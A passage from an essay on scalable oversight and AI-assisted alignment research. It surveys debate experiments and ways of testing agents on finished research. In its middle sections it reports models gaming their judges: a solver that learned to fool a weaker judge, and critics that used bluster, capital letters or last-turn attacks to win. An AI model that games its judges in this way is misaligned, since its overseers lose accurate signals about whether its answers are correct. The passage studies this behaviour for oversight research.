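Another commenter on Clymer's post noted that AI can speed up safety research well before anyone should defer to its conclusions. An agent that writes code and runs experiments is useful even if people still make every important judgement. People need to trust the agent's conclusions when they can no longer make those judgements themselves, or when they stop trying to.

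### Can a theory predict how a model will generalise?

With a good enough theory of generalisation, developers could predict from an agent's training how it would behave on the true task. Bowkis and colleagues list such a theory as future work and suggest building it from learning theory and studies of what happens inside models.

Some partial theories exist, but applying them requires information that is missing when nobody can check the answers. Yao and colleagues' theory of weak supervision, for example, requires a measurement of the supervisor's systematic bias, which can't be made without correct answers. Experiments don't yet give a reliable rule either. Hase and colleagues and Kordi and colleagues reached quite different conclusions about school and exam questions, for which they had answer keys. Predicting whether an agent will judge a safety argument correctly would require extrapolating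 much further beyond those questions.

Even an incomplete theory could be useful. It might predict when training on a proxy is likely to fail, and researchers could test those predictions on tasks with known answers.

### Can people check the parts instead?

People may be able to judge a complicated claim by breaking it into simpler ones. This idea underlies several methods of scalable oversight, the supervision of AI systems on tasks too hard for people to judge unaided. In one of these methods, debate, two AI systems argue about an answer in front of a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model. The hope is that a false answer depends on at least one false claim that the judge can check, and that the opposing system will point it out.

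Some of the parts will still be fuzzy. For example, someone assessing a safety argument may have to decide how relevant an experiment on a small model is to a much larger one, and experts may disagree. Bowkis and colleagues say that splitting up the task helps as long as each part is easier to judge than the whole, and that it is unknown how often this is true in alignment research. They also argue that current methods don't deal well with parts whose uncertainties are linked. In the example of the ten papers, a debater could help a lot by pointing out the shared assumption, but the judge would still have to decide whether the chance that it is false is 1% or 10%.

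The evidence on human judges is somewhat encouraging. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues had copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known facts about science and technology. Judges chose between two statements before and after reading a debate. In a comparison condition, a single AI adviser argued for one statement, which could be false.

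| Judge | Method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People | Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |

Debate clearly helped people more than a single adviser did. But the judges' final accuracy of 57.6% is still low, since guessing would give 50% and about half of the judges started, by design, with a false belief about the topic. The percentages fit a group of 92 people, and with a group that size, chance alone could move the final figure by about ten points either way. When the judges answered a different question on the same topic after the debate, accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the increase was not statistically significant. A weighted vote among several judges did best, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

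People are too slow to judge every answer during training, and weaker models are less dependable judges. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tests a method in which two advisers work through their disagreement step by step. In that study, the method beat debate by 6.3% on average with the weakest judges but did slightly worse with stronger ones. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which debate did better than three other forms of oversight, although all four worked less well as the supervised system became stronger.

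The best evidence on training comes from Google DeepMind. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on competition mathematics, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. The judge saw only the proposed solution in ordinary training, while in debate training it also saw a critic's attack on the solution. The judge voted eight times on each solution. The solver's reward was the share $r$ of votes that accepted the solution, and the critic's was $1-r$.

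The solver learned to fool the judge when it trained without the critic, and its accuracy rose to 72.6% and then fell. Adding the critic raised accuracy to 74.7%, and it stayed about there. Training on correct answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed 45% of the gap between that result and the solver's peak without a critic. The two-point gain is small, but the stability matters more, because a developer without correct answers can't tell when to stop training.

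However, the critic also learned to fool the judge. In early runs it wrote longer and longer attacks and won almost every time, so Kenton and colleagues had to limit it to 150 words. In a blog post about the experiment, Brown-Cohen and Kenton describe critics that wrote in capital letters and declared that a solution contained a catastrophic flaw. They point out that a word limit may also exclude a valid objection that takes longer to explain. A developer without an answer key would notice that the critic was winning too often, but would find it hard to choose a limit that stops the bluster without excluding valid objections.

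*Research update: RL on Debate Games shows Proposal Accuracy uplift alongside Judge Hacking* (2026) describes critics that first agreed with a solution and then attacked it in their last message, when the solver could no longer reply. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions, yet the solver's accuracy kept rising. This suggests that debate can improve answers even when the judge's verdicts are poor, although each method was trained only once.

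Other work suggests that the benefit of debate depends mostly on having a good critic. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026) found that most of the improvement came from the critic's first message, and further replies hardly changed the judge's verdicts. It recommends checking beforehand that the critic can tell right answers from wrong ones better than the judge can. In *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026), extra rounds made the judge harder to fool, but optimising the critic along with the solver added almost nothing.

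All of these experiments used questions with known answers, mostly in mathematics, programming and logic. Known answers were necessary to measure whether debate worked, but the results don't show whether debate would help with a question whose answer nobody can check, such as how much ten related papers should reduce somebody's concern about a model.

### Testing agents on finished research

Researchers can test a model on questions that nobody could answer until after its training data ended, and compare its conclusions with what people later found. Clymer suggests withholding alignment research done between 2020 and 2025 and seeing how much of it agents can rediscover. Carlsmith suggests asking physicists who don't know string theory to reproduce recent results in that field with an AI's help, which would test the method of supervision as well as the model.

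In May 2026, Bowkis and colleagues suggested that future research could give agents the notes, code and meeting records from a partly finished project, then compare how the agents continue it with how human researchers did. This would test many of the fuzzy choices that exams leave out, such as when to abandon an idea. They also suggest using older, weaker models for some experiments, because more research has appeared since those models' training ended.

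These tests are better evidence than exam scores because they use real research questions. But researchers would have to check carefully for leaks, since an earlier paper or talk may contain most of the answer.

Justifying strong trust would also take many projects. If an agent makes no serious error in $n$ independent projects, its true error rate is below roughly $3/n$ with 95% confidence. Thirty projects without a serious error therefore show only that the rate is below about 10%, and showing that it is below 1% takes about 300. Projects in the same field are rarely independent, so the number needed in practice would be higher.

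The answer key can be wrong as well. In 1880 an agent could have scored well on a test of recent physics by agreeing that the aether existed. Researchers can reduce this risk by choosing questions that were settled by a proof, a successful prediction or a result that others reproduced. But a good score on those questions is weaker evidence about questions that can't be settled in these ways.
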